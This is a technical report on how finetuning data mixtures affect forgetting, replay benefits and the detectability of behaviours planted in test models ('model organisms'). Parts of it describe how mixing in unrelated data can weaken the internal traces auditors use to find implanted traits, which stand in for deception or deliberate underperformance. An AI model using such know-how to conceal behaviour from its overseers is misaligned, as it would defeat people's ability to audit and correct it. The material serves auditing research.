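# How Training Data Mixture Ratios Affect the Detectability and Forgetting of Finetuned Behaviours

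## How mixtures are measured, and what forgetting and detection mean

Finetuning is the further training of a language model that has already been pretrained. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large, general body of text, such as a crawl of the web. Finetuning continues the same kind of training on a dataset that is usually orders of magnitude smaller and serves one purpose. The dataset might contain a company's internal documents or a few thousand sample conversations. In AI safety research, it often contains material that teaches the model a known odd habit, so that other researchers can test whether their tools find it.

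Target data are the examples that teach the new behaviour, fact or skill. Developers often add unrelated data, such as web text or ordinary chat, which do not show the target behaviour. The ratio between the two affects how much the model keeps of its old abilities, how firmly it learns the new behaviour, and whether an auditor who does not know the purpose of the finetuning can work it out.

### Interference and rehearsal

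Researchers began mixing old data into new training because of a failure they had found in much smaller networks. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a neural network 17 addition sums involving the number one, then 17 involving the number two. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within the first five trials on the new ones, and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth trial, the network answered none of the old sums correctly. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list forget the first one gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's failure catastrophic interference, and complained that earlier descriptions had treated such interference "as if it were mild and/or readily avoided".

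Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in multilayer networks trained on items one after another. He tried several variants of the network, including one with prelearned memory, but none solved the problem.

A trained network is at one point in the space of all possible weight settings. Training on new items moves it to a point that suits those items, without keeping it near settings that also suit the old ones. French adds that this space has "weight cliffs", places where even a short move ruins earlier learning. New learning can overwrite old because both use the same weights, but sharing weights also lets the network generalise, so the cause is hard to remove. Some early remedies made the network's internal representations of different items overlap less, but this tended to worsen generalisation.

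Another remedy is to change the data instead of the network. In 1995 Anthony Robins studied rehearsal, in which the network keeps training on some old items while it learns new ones. For cases where the old items no longer existed, he made substitutes by feeding random inputs to the trained network and recording its outputs, then mixed those pairs with the new items. Replay in language models follows the same principle, though researchers usually define old data more loosely. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) use fresh web text from the same kind of source as the pretraining corpus, because such text is plentiful, and do not require that the model has already seen it. When they finetuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on Basque, they had to approximate even the source, because Meta has not released the pretraining data.

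### The mixture loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training examples. Let L_target be the average loss on target data and L_unrelated the average loss on unrelated data, and let p be the probability that the next training example comes from the unrelated pool. The loss that training lowers is then

L = (1 − p) L_target + p L_unrelated.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, write the formula for the case where the unrelated data come from the pretraining corpus, and they read its last term as a regulariser. A regulariser is an addition to the training objective that makes some solutions more expensive than they would be on the target data alone. Dividing the whole expression by (1 − p) does not move its minimum and makes the reading plain:

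L_target + λ L_unrelated, where λ = p / (1 − p).

With 1% unrelated data the weight λ is about 0.01, and with equal parts it is 1.

The effect of the second term changes during training. A pretrained model already predicts web text about as well as it can, so at the start of finetuning the unrelated examples push its weights in no consistent direction. When training on the target examples changes the weights in ways that worsen predictions on unrelated text, L_unrelated rises and its gradient opposes those changes. It does not oppose changes that leave those predictions intact. Unrelated data therefore most directly protect the abilities they exercise, and web passages give little direct information about how to hold a conversation. Drift penalties differ from mixing because they directly penalise departures from the model's original weights or outputs.

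The same term discourages the model from favouring the finetuning topic in every context. If every training example is about baking cakes, the model can lower its loss with a constant bias towards baking, whatever the input. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) suspect that this constant bias is why narrow finetuning is so easy to read from a model's internals. The bias makes predictions worse on passages about football or tax law, so when the mixture includes such passages, training pushes the model to confine the bias to text about baking.

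Regularisation need not worsen performance on the new task. Bethune and colleagues found that where target data were scarce, mixing in some pretraining data could lower the loss on held-out target text because it slowed overfitting, but too much left the model too little capacity for the new domain. Kotha and Liang measured the benefit as data efficiency. In their small controlled models, finetuning without replay would have needed up to 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss as finetuning with replay.

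### Shares, ratios and counts

In the formula, p is the fraction of training examples that are unrelated. Papers on test models more often give the ratio of target to unrelated data, 1:r, which converts to p = r / (1 + r). The weight λ above equals r, so in a 1:2 mixture the unrelated loss has twice the weight of the target loss. The last column of the table shows how many unrelated examples go with 40,000 target examples, the number that Minder and colleagues used.

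| Target to unrelated | Unrelated share | Target share | Unrelated examples added to 40,000 target examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0.01 | 1% | 99% | 400 |
| 1:0.05 | 5% | 95% | 2,000 |
| 1:0.1 | 9% | 91% | 4,000 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 50% | 40,000 |
| 1:2 | 67% | 33% | 80,000 |

On a common scale, experiments on forgetting and experiments on detection cover different ranges of unrelated data. Bethune and colleagues tried shares from zero to 5%, while Minder and colleagues tried 9% to 67%. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) and *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), which both study how training methods shape test models, used 50% throughout. A "small amount" of unrelated data can therefore mean one example in a hundred in one paper and one in eleven in another.

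The share of each kind of data in a mixture also depends on the unit used to count it. Bethune and colleagues train on sequences of equal length, so their share is the same in examples and in tokens. In other studies the two can differ widely. Wang and colleagues trained models to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions, with only the answer choice as the training target, and mixed in chat data at 1:1. An answer choice is a few tokens long, while a chat reply can run to hundreds, so the unrelated chat data makes up far more than half of the tokens the model had to learn to produce. Kotha and Liang count training steps, and their replay fraction covers only the finetuning stage.

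The share of unrelated data in a mixture also doesn't measure how varied that data is. Szablewski and colleagues discovered after their experiments that the chat dataset they had mixed in contained many duplicates, so their models probably saw some of the unrelated examples repeatedly. Unrelated data still made up half the mixture by count, but it included fewer distinct examples than that count.

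### Adding and replacing

A ratio also doesn't show whether the experimenter added unrelated examples to the target data or replaced some of the target data with them. Suppose a team has 40,000 target examples and wants a 1:1 mixture. It can add 40,000 unrelated examples, doubling the dataset, or keep the total at 40,000 and replace half of the target examples. Both mixtures are 50% unrelated, but one model learns from 40,000 target examples and the other from 20,000. At a 1:2 ratio of target to unrelated examples, the counts are 40,000 and about 13,300.

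Replacing target examples with other data therefore reduces both their share of the mixture and their number. If the implanted behaviour or its traces are then weaker, the cause may be dilution, or the model may have had fewer target examples to learn from. The second explanation is plausible because Minder and colleagues report that using fewer target examples, without any mixing, also weakened the traces in the model's internals and made the model learn the implanted facts less well. Their mixing experiment avoids this ambiguity by keeping the number of target examples at 40,000 and adding web text.

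Adding unrelated data lengthens training. If unrelated data makes up a share p of the mixture, a run that still covers all the target data takes 1 / (1 − p) times as many steps, or twice as many at 1:1 and three times as many at 1:2. The mixed model then differs from the unmixed one in both training length and training data. Kotha and Liang accept the extra steps for finetuning, where computing power is rarely the constraint. In their controlled experiments, which included pretraining, they removed one pretraining step for every step that replay added to finetuning. The amount of target data and the total training length both stayed constant, so only the position of the generic text changed.

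Other studies hold something else constant. Bethune and colleagues fix the pool of target text, train on it repeatedly, and compare models at the step where the loss on held-out target text is lowest. Adding more unrelated data delays that step, so the models have trained for different lengths of time, but each has learned the target domain about as well as it is going to. Szablewski and colleagues instead adjust the learning rate and the amount of training data until their models show the implanted behaviour about equally often. This design can test whether mixing hides a behaviour of a given strength, but not how mixing affects a fixed training recipe, where the behaviour itself may weaken. Some disagreement between published results probably comes from this difference in design.

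### Forgetting and erasure

The literature uses "forgetting" for two kinds of loss, which a mixture affects differently. In this report, forgetting means losing abilities or knowledge that the model had before finetuning, and erasure means losing the implanted behaviour during further training.

Bethune and colleagues measure forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, which reflects everything the corpus covers but doesn't show which ability suffered. Wang and colleagues use specific tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which another language model grades the replies in a conversation. A model can do well on the exam and badly in conversation. The natural measure of erasure is the expression rate, which is how often the model shows the implanted behaviour on prompts meant to bring it out, measured before and after the further training.

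In both forgetting during finetuning and erasure in a later round of training, new training disturbs what earlier training stored in the weights. During finetuning, the unrelated data is part of the loss, so it directly counteracts forgetting. A later round of training, perhaps by another party with other data, no longer includes the original mixture in its objective. The mixture can then affect erasure only through the weights it produced, and no formula as simple as the mixture loss predicts whether those weights will make the behaviour harder or easier to erase.

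A network whose performance on old material drops to zero may not have forgotten it completely. French describes a "savings" measure, which Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed from the nineteenth-century memory researcher Ebbinghaus, that tracks how long a network takes to relearn the old answers. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often relearned very quickly, though later work found cases where more had been lost. The review also describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They adjusted to the return to 40 seconds no faster than they had to the previous switch, as if they had entirely forgotten the first lesson. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later shift between them rapidly. French thinks a simple network would behave in almost exactly this way, which suggests that learning things together can leave a different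 internal arrangement from learning them in turn.

### Test models and three senses of "detectable"

Much of the evidence about mixtures and detection comes from test models, which the literature calls model organisms. Researchers deliberately train these models to have a known behaviour, then check whether an auditing method finds it. The behaviours are often harmless. Szablewski and colleagues built models that present false claims about baking cakes as true, that favour Italian dishes whenever food comes up, or that bring submarines into any discussion of the military. Such models stand in for ones with more harmful traits, like deception or deliberate underperformance on tests, that might arise in ordinary training without anyone intending them.

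Calling the trait of such a model "detectable" can mean at least three things.

A trait may be visible enough in ordinary outputs that an unsuspecting user would notice it in everyday conversation. Szablewski and colleagues check for this by measuring how often the behaviour appears in replies to prompts that should not elicit it. Across the models they trained directly, the rate averaged 0.14% and reached at most 1.0%. They also gave output samples to a language model without telling it what to look for, and for most of the models it found almost nothing.

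The expression rate measures how often a trait appears under targeted prompts, so it presupposes that the tester knows where to look. A model can mention submarines in most conversations about war and still go unnoticed by an auditor who never raises the subject. A high rate on targeted prompts can also mislead if the model shows the behaviour indiscriminately. Wang and colleagues trained one model to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. A model that gave everybody this diagnosis would score perfectly on questions about female patients, so the team also asked the same questions with the patient's sex changed or removed, and wanted a low rate there.

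Finally, a trait may be visible in the model's internals. As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. White-box methods try to detect the trait from these activations or from how finetuning has changed them. The simplest way to measure the change is the activation difference, which is the finetuned model's activations minus the original model's on the same text. The text can be unrelated to the trait. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, an automated auditor with activation differences and five exchanges with the models identified the broad aim of the finetuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an auditor restricted to chat with fifty exchanges. This comparison requires access to the original model, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many deployed systems have no natural reference model.

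Unrelated data could move these three kinds of visibility in different directions. It may stop a behaviour from appearing in everyday replies while leaving it fully present under the right prompts, or it may weaken the traces in the activations only because it has weakened the behaviour itself. A claim that mixing "reduces detectability" is therefore hard to interpret without the kind of visibility being measured and the expression rate.

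### Why realism matters

Auditing tools are tested on whether they can find planted traits, and the results apply to real systems only if the planted traits resemble real ones. Minder and colleagues found that narrow finetuning leaves strong readable traces in a model, while broad finetuning of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant leaves few or none. A tool that succeeds on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting a by-product of the narrow training, in which case its score overstates how well it would detect a trait that arose in ordinary training.

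A test model that finetuning has damaged may also make a detection tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models in Szablewski and colleagues' collection with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's activations into words. It recovered the planted trait better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. These are correlations, and in the medical models the relation varied with the bias. For the bias about women, models that had kept more of their chat quality revealed less of the trait. Wang and colleagues conclude that builders of test models should check that the behaviour is present when it should be, that general abilities survive, and that the model's text and activations look natural beside the original's.

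Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as the implanted behaviour can tolerate, while Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so. Their experiments differed. Minder and colleagues diluted synthetic documents about false facts with web text, and their models had strong traces to remove. Wang and colleagues added chat data to short medical answers, and their models' activations showed almost no trace of the bias even before mixing. The chat data also introduced traces of its own. When the mixed models reasoned step by step, a judge could tell their reasoning from the original model's more easily than before mixing in all six comparisons, partly because the models had picked up the formatting of the chat corpus. Bullet lists appeared in 11.1% of their reasoning texts, against 1.5% of the original model's.

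## How small amounts of old data prevent forgetting in finetuning

Researchers who build test models often make half of the mixture unrelated data, but far smaller shares can reduce forgetting. Bethune and colleagues found that when 1% of the finetuning examples came from the pretraining corpus, their models kept most of their ability to predict general web text and learned the new domain about as well as without it. They offer 1% as a rule of thumb. Their experiment was large enough to show how the effect depends on the model and on the amount and subject of the target data, and therefore where the rule could fail.

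### Fifteen hundred finetuning runs

The team pretrained five GPT-2-style language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network). Each trained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter from RedPajama V2, a corpus of web text. The team then finetuned each model on twelve domains from the Pile, a public collection of text. The domains included arXiv papers, GitHub code, Enron company emails, European Parliament proceedings, English Wikipedia, and DM Mathematics, which contains generated school-style maths problems.

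To simulate an organisation with little data of its own, the team cut each domain's text to five sizes between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. They mixed in pretraining data at shares of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5%. Combining five models, five amounts of target text, five shares and twelve domains gave 1,500 runs. Each run lasted 12,000 steps, long enough for every model to overfit.

In all the runs, the loss on held-out target text follows a U-shaped curve. It falls early in finetuning as the model learns the domain's vocabulary and style. But the target set is small, so the model soon trains on the same passages again and begins to memorise them. This overfitting makes the held-out loss rise, even as the loss on the training passages keeps falling towards zero. Loss on pretraining text rises throughout the run.

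Forgetting grows as training goes on, so any comparison between models depends on when training stops. Bethune and colleagues take each model at the step where its held-out loss is lowest, which is where a developer watching that loss would stop. At a fixed step count, some models would still be learning while others had already overfitted. With a larger target set, the held-out loss reaches its minimum later, so the model trains for longer, drifts further and forgets more. A developer who trains past the minimum, perhaps to strengthen an implanted behaviour, should expect more forgetting than Bethune and colleagues report.

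The absolute amount of old text was tiny. In one example with a 1% share, the model reached the bottom of its U-shaped loss curve after about 1,800 steps of 32 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. That comes to 59 million tokens, of which about 600,000 were pretraining text. Even the smallest model had been pretrained on 5.1 billion tokens.

Old text that makes up 1% of the mixture can reduce forgetting, even though its weight in the loss is only about 0.01. Bethune and colleagues describe the old text as an anchor that helps the model retain useful features. This small weight is enough plausibly because a small target set leaves most of the model's behaviour undetermined. Many parameter settings fit the target text about equally well, and even a small loss term on old text can steer training towards those that still predict web text.

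### A formula for the rise in loss

For each domain, Bethune and colleagues fitted a formula to the 125 combinations of model size, target data and share:

L_pt = L_pt⁰ + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

The symbols have these meanings:

- L_pt is the loss on held-out pretraining text after finetuning, and L_pt⁰ is the same loss before it. The difference between them is the measure of forgetting.
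- D is the number of distinct target tokens available, however often the model trains on them.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- p is the share of pretraining data in the mixture, from 0 to 1.
- A sets the overall size of the effect in a domain.
- β says how fast forgetting grows with more target data, and α how fast it shrinks in larger models.
- B says how strongly pretraining data counteracts forgetting.
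- E is a small rise in loss that remains whatever the values of the rest.

The formula multiplies N by (1 + B·p), so mixing in old data has the same effect on forgetting as finetuning a model that is larger by that factor. Bethune and colleagues suggest that a fraction p of the parameters stays reserved for the old task, and that each of these is as effective as B parameters because the pretrained features already suit that task. This is an interpretation of the fit, and they did not check for such a division inside the models.

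The constant E means that even a huge model finetuned on hardly any target data would forget something. The cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. Pretraining ended with a very low rate, which lets a model settle into a good solution. Finetuning then used a constant, higher rate, which undid part of that settling and would have done so even with pure pretraining text. E was 0.05 or 0.06 in all twelve domains, and no share of old data removes it.

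For a given model and target set, p changes only the middle term, which it divides by (1 + B·p)^α. For DM Mathematics, B is 9,135 and α is 0.74, so one per cent of old data (p = 0.01) divides the middle term by 92.35^0.74, or about 28. For English Wikipedia, B is 287 and α is 0.53, so the same share only divides the term by about 2. The table applies this calculation to five of the domains and three of the shares.

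| Target domain | B | α | Reduction at 0.1% | Reduction at 1% | Reduction at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics | 9,135 | 0.74 | 5.6-fold | 28-fold | 93-fold |
| European Parliament | 1,849 | 0.74 | 2.2-fold | 9.0-fold | 29-fold |
| arXiv papers | 544 | 0.74 | 1.4-fold | 4.0-fold | 12-fold |
| OpenWebText2 | 1,544 | 0.32 | 1.3-fold | 2.4-fold | 4.0-fold |
| English Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 1.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 4.3-fold |

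DM Mathematics is an outlier. In ten of the twelve domains, 1% old data reduces forgetting by a factor of between 2 and about 5.5, which is useful but far from complete protection.

Bethune and colleagues attribute the gap between mathematics and Wikipedia to how much each differs from the pretraining data. Generated maths problems look nothing like ordinary web pages, so a model has to change a lot to learn them, and the problems don't help it retain its general English. Wikipedia articles resemble much of the web, so training on them helps maintain many of the model's old skills and leaves less forgetting for mixed-in data to prevent.

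With the constants fitted for the 41-million-parameter model and 30 million target tokens, the middle term is about 1.8 for mathematics and 0.12 for Wikipedia when the mixture contains no old data. When old data makes up 1% of the mixture, the term is about 0.06 for both. Mixing helps much more with mathematics because finetuning on mathematics alone causes much more forgetting.

A domain's distance from the pretraining corpus does not explain every coefficient. OpenWebText2 consists of web pages, so it should be close to that corpus, yet its B is more than five times Wikipedia's. Its low α cancels most of the difference, so B alone is a poor guide to how much a domain benefits.

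The formula's predicted losses differ from the observed ones by 0.49% on average, compared with more than 0.82% for a version that adds separate terms instead of multiplying them. When the team fitted the constants only on models of up to 334 million parameters and up to 3 million target tokens, the formula predicted the results for the two largest models on larger target sets with an error of 0.83%. A developer could therefore estimate forgetting from a half-hour run before starting a seven-hour one. However, these percentages refer to the whole loss, most of which was there before finetuning. If the total is around 3, an error of 0.49% is about 0.015, which is negligible next to a rise of 1.8 but close to the middle term of 0.02 that the formula gives for the largest model on Wikipedia.

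### What the 1% rule leaves out

The rule describes average loss on general web text. In the arXiv runs, Bethune and colleagues also used that loss to calculate how much pretraining was wasted. Even with 1% of old data in the mixture, the smallest models lost as much as 80% of their pretraining progress. Late in pretraining, lowering the loss slightly takes a great deal of computation, so a loss curve that looks almost flat can still correspond to a large setback by this measure.

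An average can also stay level while particular abilities disappear. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They asked models the same questions before and after further training, counted answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right, and corrected for lucky guesses. After instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into one that follows requests, models improved in mathematics but also had losses, which were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge. They also saw code-specialised models answer an ordinary question and then append a program. Testing how well a model predicts web text would hardly detect that fault, since the test does not require the model to answer in the requested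 form.

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on German or legal text. They measured forgetting both as a rise in loss on general text and as a fall in accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages. After German training without replay, the loss of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on general text had risen by 0.419 and its accuracy had fallen by 10.8 percentage points. With a 32% replay share, loss rose by only 0.019 and accuracy fell by 3.9 points, so replay removed 95% of the rise in loss but less than two thirds of the fall in accuracy.

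Part of that discrepancy comes from the replay data. Alibaba has not released Qwen's pretraining corpus, so the team substituted the corpus NVIDIA used for its Nemotron models. Qwen had not fully learned that text, so it could lower its loss there by learning something new, which masked what it forgot elsewhere. The masking was worst for reasoning and mathematics.

But forgetting also remained when Thede and colleagues replayed a model's own pretraining data. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on legal text with 10% replay, ten times the share in the rule of thumb, and its accuracy still fell by 6.7 points. One likely reason is the amount of target data. The adaptation sets held around 5 billion tokens, over 150 times as many as the largest set used by Bethune and colleagues, whose formula shows forgetting increasing with the amount of target data (D). Thede and colleagues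 ran each condition only once, so small differences between settings mean little, but a fall of several points with 10% replay is hard to reconcile with a universal 1% rule.

They also found that a fixed share of replay data protects some kinds of knowledge better than others. When they sorted the replay data into categories such as mathematics textbooks and web text, the categories that suffered most without replay still suffered most with 17% or 32% of it. Some of the replayed text covered knowledge that the model would have kept anyway. Their alternative method chooses replay examples during training according to how much the model's loss on them has risen since training began. In the legal experiment, general loss rose by 0.071 with this method, compared with 0.125 with the 10% mixture at the same level of adaptation, and accuracy fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. For Nemotron's German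 training, the method settled on an average replay share of 24% without anyone having to choose that number in advance.

A larger share of old data can slow the learning of new material or lengthen training. Thede and colleagues gave every mixture the same number of training tokens, which *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) calls compute-equivalent replay, and found that higher replay shares slowed the learning of German or law. If developers instead add the old data to the full set of new data, training takes a third more steps at a 25% share, but only about 1% more at a 1% share. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more replay helped models of equal size both retain more and learn more, but that for large models, using extra computation to train a bigger model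 helped more than raising the replay share above 25%.

Forgetting also depends on how much of the model's capacity pretraining has already used. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained two small transformers on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then finetuned both on Spanish while constraining the models' predictions on old text to stay close to what they were. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one had so little spare capacity that every improvement in Spanish made its English worse, and changing the strength of the constraint only traded one against the other. Bethune and colleagues trained their models on 100 tokens per parameter, close to the low end of this range. Developers of small commercial models now go as high as 60,000,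 because a small, heavily trained model is cheap to run. A small share of old data may prevent less forgetting in such models than the 1% rule implies.

Finally, the rule assumes varied data from the right source. Bethune and colleagues tested variety by giving the smallest model between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens of distinct pretraining text to replay, while keeping the replay share at 1%. Very little text was enough in short runs, but in long runs the model saw the same passages many times and began to memorise them as well, so its loss on other pretraining text rose. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for facts about people. A replay set with two biographies each for half of the people and none for the rest led to noticeably more forgetting than a set of about the same size that covered a wider range of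 people.

Replay data from the wrong source can make forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. For replay, they substituted the open pretraining data of another model family, OLMo 3. With ordinary next-token training on that text, the chat model forgot more than it did with no replay. They suspect that the substitute text was just another new distribution for the model to learn. Text that the model generated itself worked better. They gave the model only the token that marks the start of a document, and it produced pages that resembled pretraining data.

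Within these limits, people who build test models can use the 1% rule as an easy first precaution against general damage. They can't use it to judge how well finetuning is concealed, because the experiments that weakened the traces of finetuning in a model's activations used mixtures with at least 9% unrelated data.

### Better results on the new task

Bethune and colleagues left the share of old data out of their formula for target loss because it had so little effect in most of their runs. The exceptions were small models with little target data, which did slightly better with some old text in the mixture. Kotha and Liang deliberately looked for this benefit, using much larger shares of old data, between 25% and 87.5% of the finetuning steps.

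Their main experiments used models with 150 million parameters and 4 billion training tokens in total. Nearly all of these tokens came from C4, a filtered crawl of the web. The target data were 4 million tokens from one of three sources: FineMath (mathematical web pages), StarCoder (program code) or Flan (instructions with answers). For a fair comparison, they first tuned the baseline without replay as well as they could, including its learning rate and the number of passes over the target data. Models could train for up to 64 passes before the held-out loss began to rise.

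A fall in loss of a few hundredths is hard to judge, so Kotha and Liang translated losses into amounts of data. They took one reference recipe, which spreads the target data evenly through training, and ran it with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens. Through the resulting losses they drew a curve of the form L(D) = a·D^b + c. For any other training method, one can then read off the D at which the curve reaches that method's loss. This is the method's effective amount of target data. The gain from replay is a ratio:

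data-efficiency gain = D at the loss with replay / D at the loss without replay

At a gain of 1.87, replay makes 4 million target tokens worth about 7.5 million.

The ratio depends on both the improvement in loss and how steeply the loss falls as target data is added. The flatter the curve, the more extra target data it would take to match a given improvement. Kotha and Liang remark that replay improved the loss by a fairly constant amount across the three domains, although the ratios differ widely.

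They ran a second series for developers who control all of training. In this series, the target stage shares a single learning-rate schedule with pretraining, a setup known as mid-training, and they also tried moving part of the target data to an earlier stage. Each gain below is relative to the tuned baseline of the same series, which uses no replay and keeps all the target data for the final stage.

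| Target data | Finetuning with replay | Mid-training with replay | Mid-training, best mix of replay and earlier target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan (instructions) | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath (mathematics) | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder (code) | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The paper is inconsistent about which domain had the largest gains. Its results sections report both 1.87 and 2.06 for Flan, while the caption to its first figure gives both numbers for FineMath. The results sections are almost certainly right. In their discussion, Kotha and Liang calculate that replay alone achieves 67.4% of the best possible gain for FineMath and 46.0% for Flan, on a logarithmic scale. Since log(1.85) is 67.4% of log(2.49) and log(2.06) is 46% of log(4.80), the percentages fit only if 2.06 is the Flan figure.

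### Why old data might help with new material

Surprisingly, training on less relevant text can improve the relevant skill. Kotha and Liang propose two explanations and regard neither as settled. One is that the loss jumps in the first few steps of finetuning before it recovers, and replay helps by making the change of data less abrupt and by lengthening the finetuning stage, which leaves more time to recover.

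The other explanation is overfitting. A linear regression in 400 dimensions illustrates this. The model first learns one set of coefficients from plentiful data, then has to learn a slightly different set from a few noisy points. With fewer points than dimensions, it fits the noise exactly and can end up worse than a random guess. Replaying some of the original points limits this error, though in this toy problem a direct penalty on large coefficients worked better. In the language models, weight decay, the nearest equivalent to that penalty, barely helped, so replay seems to restrain the model in a way that the usual penalty does not.

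A third account, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026), describes more than 250 training runs and compares mixtures with the total computation and number of target tokens held fixed. Its main model, with 630 million parameters, was pretrained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then trained on another 21 billion tokens, some of them from FineMath. Because the number of maths tokens was fixed, mixing web text into the final stage meant starting the maths earlier. This mixing lowered the final loss on maths when the learning rate fell steadily throughout this period, but raised it when the rate stayed constant, in which case a final stage of pure maths gave the best result.

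The reversal seems to come from timing. When the learning rate falls during training, the last examples change the weights very little, so target data saved for the end is partly wasted. Mixing moves some of that data earlier, when it has more effect. The best schedules in these runs kept the rate high after maths entered the mixture and lowered it only over the last 10% to 40% of the maths period.

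Timing could explain some of Kotha and Liang's mid-training gains. Without replay, 32 passes over the 4 million target tokens filled only the last 3% of their run. The learning rate declined over the last 10%, so it had already dropped by more than two thirds when the target data arrived. With a 75% replay share, the target stage filled the last 12.5% of the run and began before the decline. The finetuning gains are harder to explain this way, because each finetuning stage had its own learning-rate schedule, which spanned the whole stage with or without replay. In the October runs, the models saw each maths token at most once, so we cannot tell from them how replay affects the overfitting that comes with dozens of repetitions.

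### Larger models and rare material

Kotha and Liang tested their advice on two tasks with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. In the first, a chat model learned to navigate websites from a limited number of human demonstrations. Without replay, it reached an accuracy of 32.86%. Adding general instruction-and-answer data improved this by up to 4.5%, while tuning weight decay without replay improved it by less than 2%. The general data also helped more than demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset, which suggests that preserving the model's earlier training mattered more than similarity to the task.

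The second task was Basque, which makes up about 0.035% of Common Crawl, the web archive behind many pretraining corpora. The model trained on 200 million Basque tokens, with SlimPajama, a public web corpus, as replay data. Replay raised accuracy on a Basque test of everyday cause and effect by up to 2%, and a wide range of replay shares helped. Its effect on loss shrank as the Basque text grew from 40 million to 200 million tokens, but it still improved accuracy. These improvements are modest and come from one test per task, but they are in the same direction as the small-model results and require only some additional training.

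Kotha and Liang chose both tasks because Llama had probably seen little of this material in pretraining. In the controlled runs, they had varied how much of the target data the model saw before the final stage. The replay share mattered a great deal when the model had seen none of the code beforehand, but when three quarters of the code had appeared in the earlier stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes made the loss worse. If a model already knows something of the domain, the final stage is a smaller change for it and fewer of the target examples are new, so replay has less disruption and overfitting to prevent.

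This pattern holds when earlier exposure to the same material varies, but not when comparing different materials. C4 excludes code by design, so StarCoder is the rarest of the three target sets, yet it gained the least from replay during finetuning and tolerated the smallest share of it. When the target data is further from ordinary text, the model may need to spend more of its training steps on that data, leaving fewer for replay. If the share of unrelated data is very high, the model may fail to learn the target data at all.

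Replay also cannot make up for introducing the target data late. For instructions, replay alone gave a 2.06-fold gain, while the best schedule, which also moved target data into the earlier stage, gave a 4.80-fold gain. Models with one billion parameters show the same limit on symbolic music, which looks little like web text. Some were trained on a 300-million-token music corpus during pretraining, where it made up a few per cent of all tokens, and again during finetuning. The rest were trained on it only during finetuning. The models with early exposure finished with a lower loss on unseen music whether the finetuning mixture contained 0, 10 or 20% general text. A 10% replay share helped the models without early exposure, but their loss remained well above that of early-exposure models finetuned without replay.

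Early exposure also reduced forgetting, because a model that already predicts music fairly well needs less finetuning and drifts less. But with only 3 million tokens of music, a long pretraining run repeats the same pieces so often that the model overfits before finetuning begins. Most people also finetune a model that somebody else pretrained, so they cannot choose early exposure, but they can always add old or general text to the finetuning data.

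## Penalties on model drift compared with mixed-in data

A developer can penalise change directly, instead of adding old or general text, by giving the training loss a second term that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Researchers have measured that movement in the weights, activations and outputs, and the choice of measure affects what the model can still learn.

### Springs on the weights

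Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, penalised movement of the weights. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, applies to a network that has learned task A and now has to learn task B. It minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θ_i is the i-th weight, θ_A,i is the value that weight had after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, with a strength proportional to F_i. F_i comes from the Fisher information matrix and measures how strongly changing that weight affects the network's predictions on task A. With λ = 1, moving a weight 0.1 from its old value adds a penalty of 0.5 if F_i is 100, and 0.00005 if F_i is 0.01. New learning therefore goes mostly into weights that matter little for task A.

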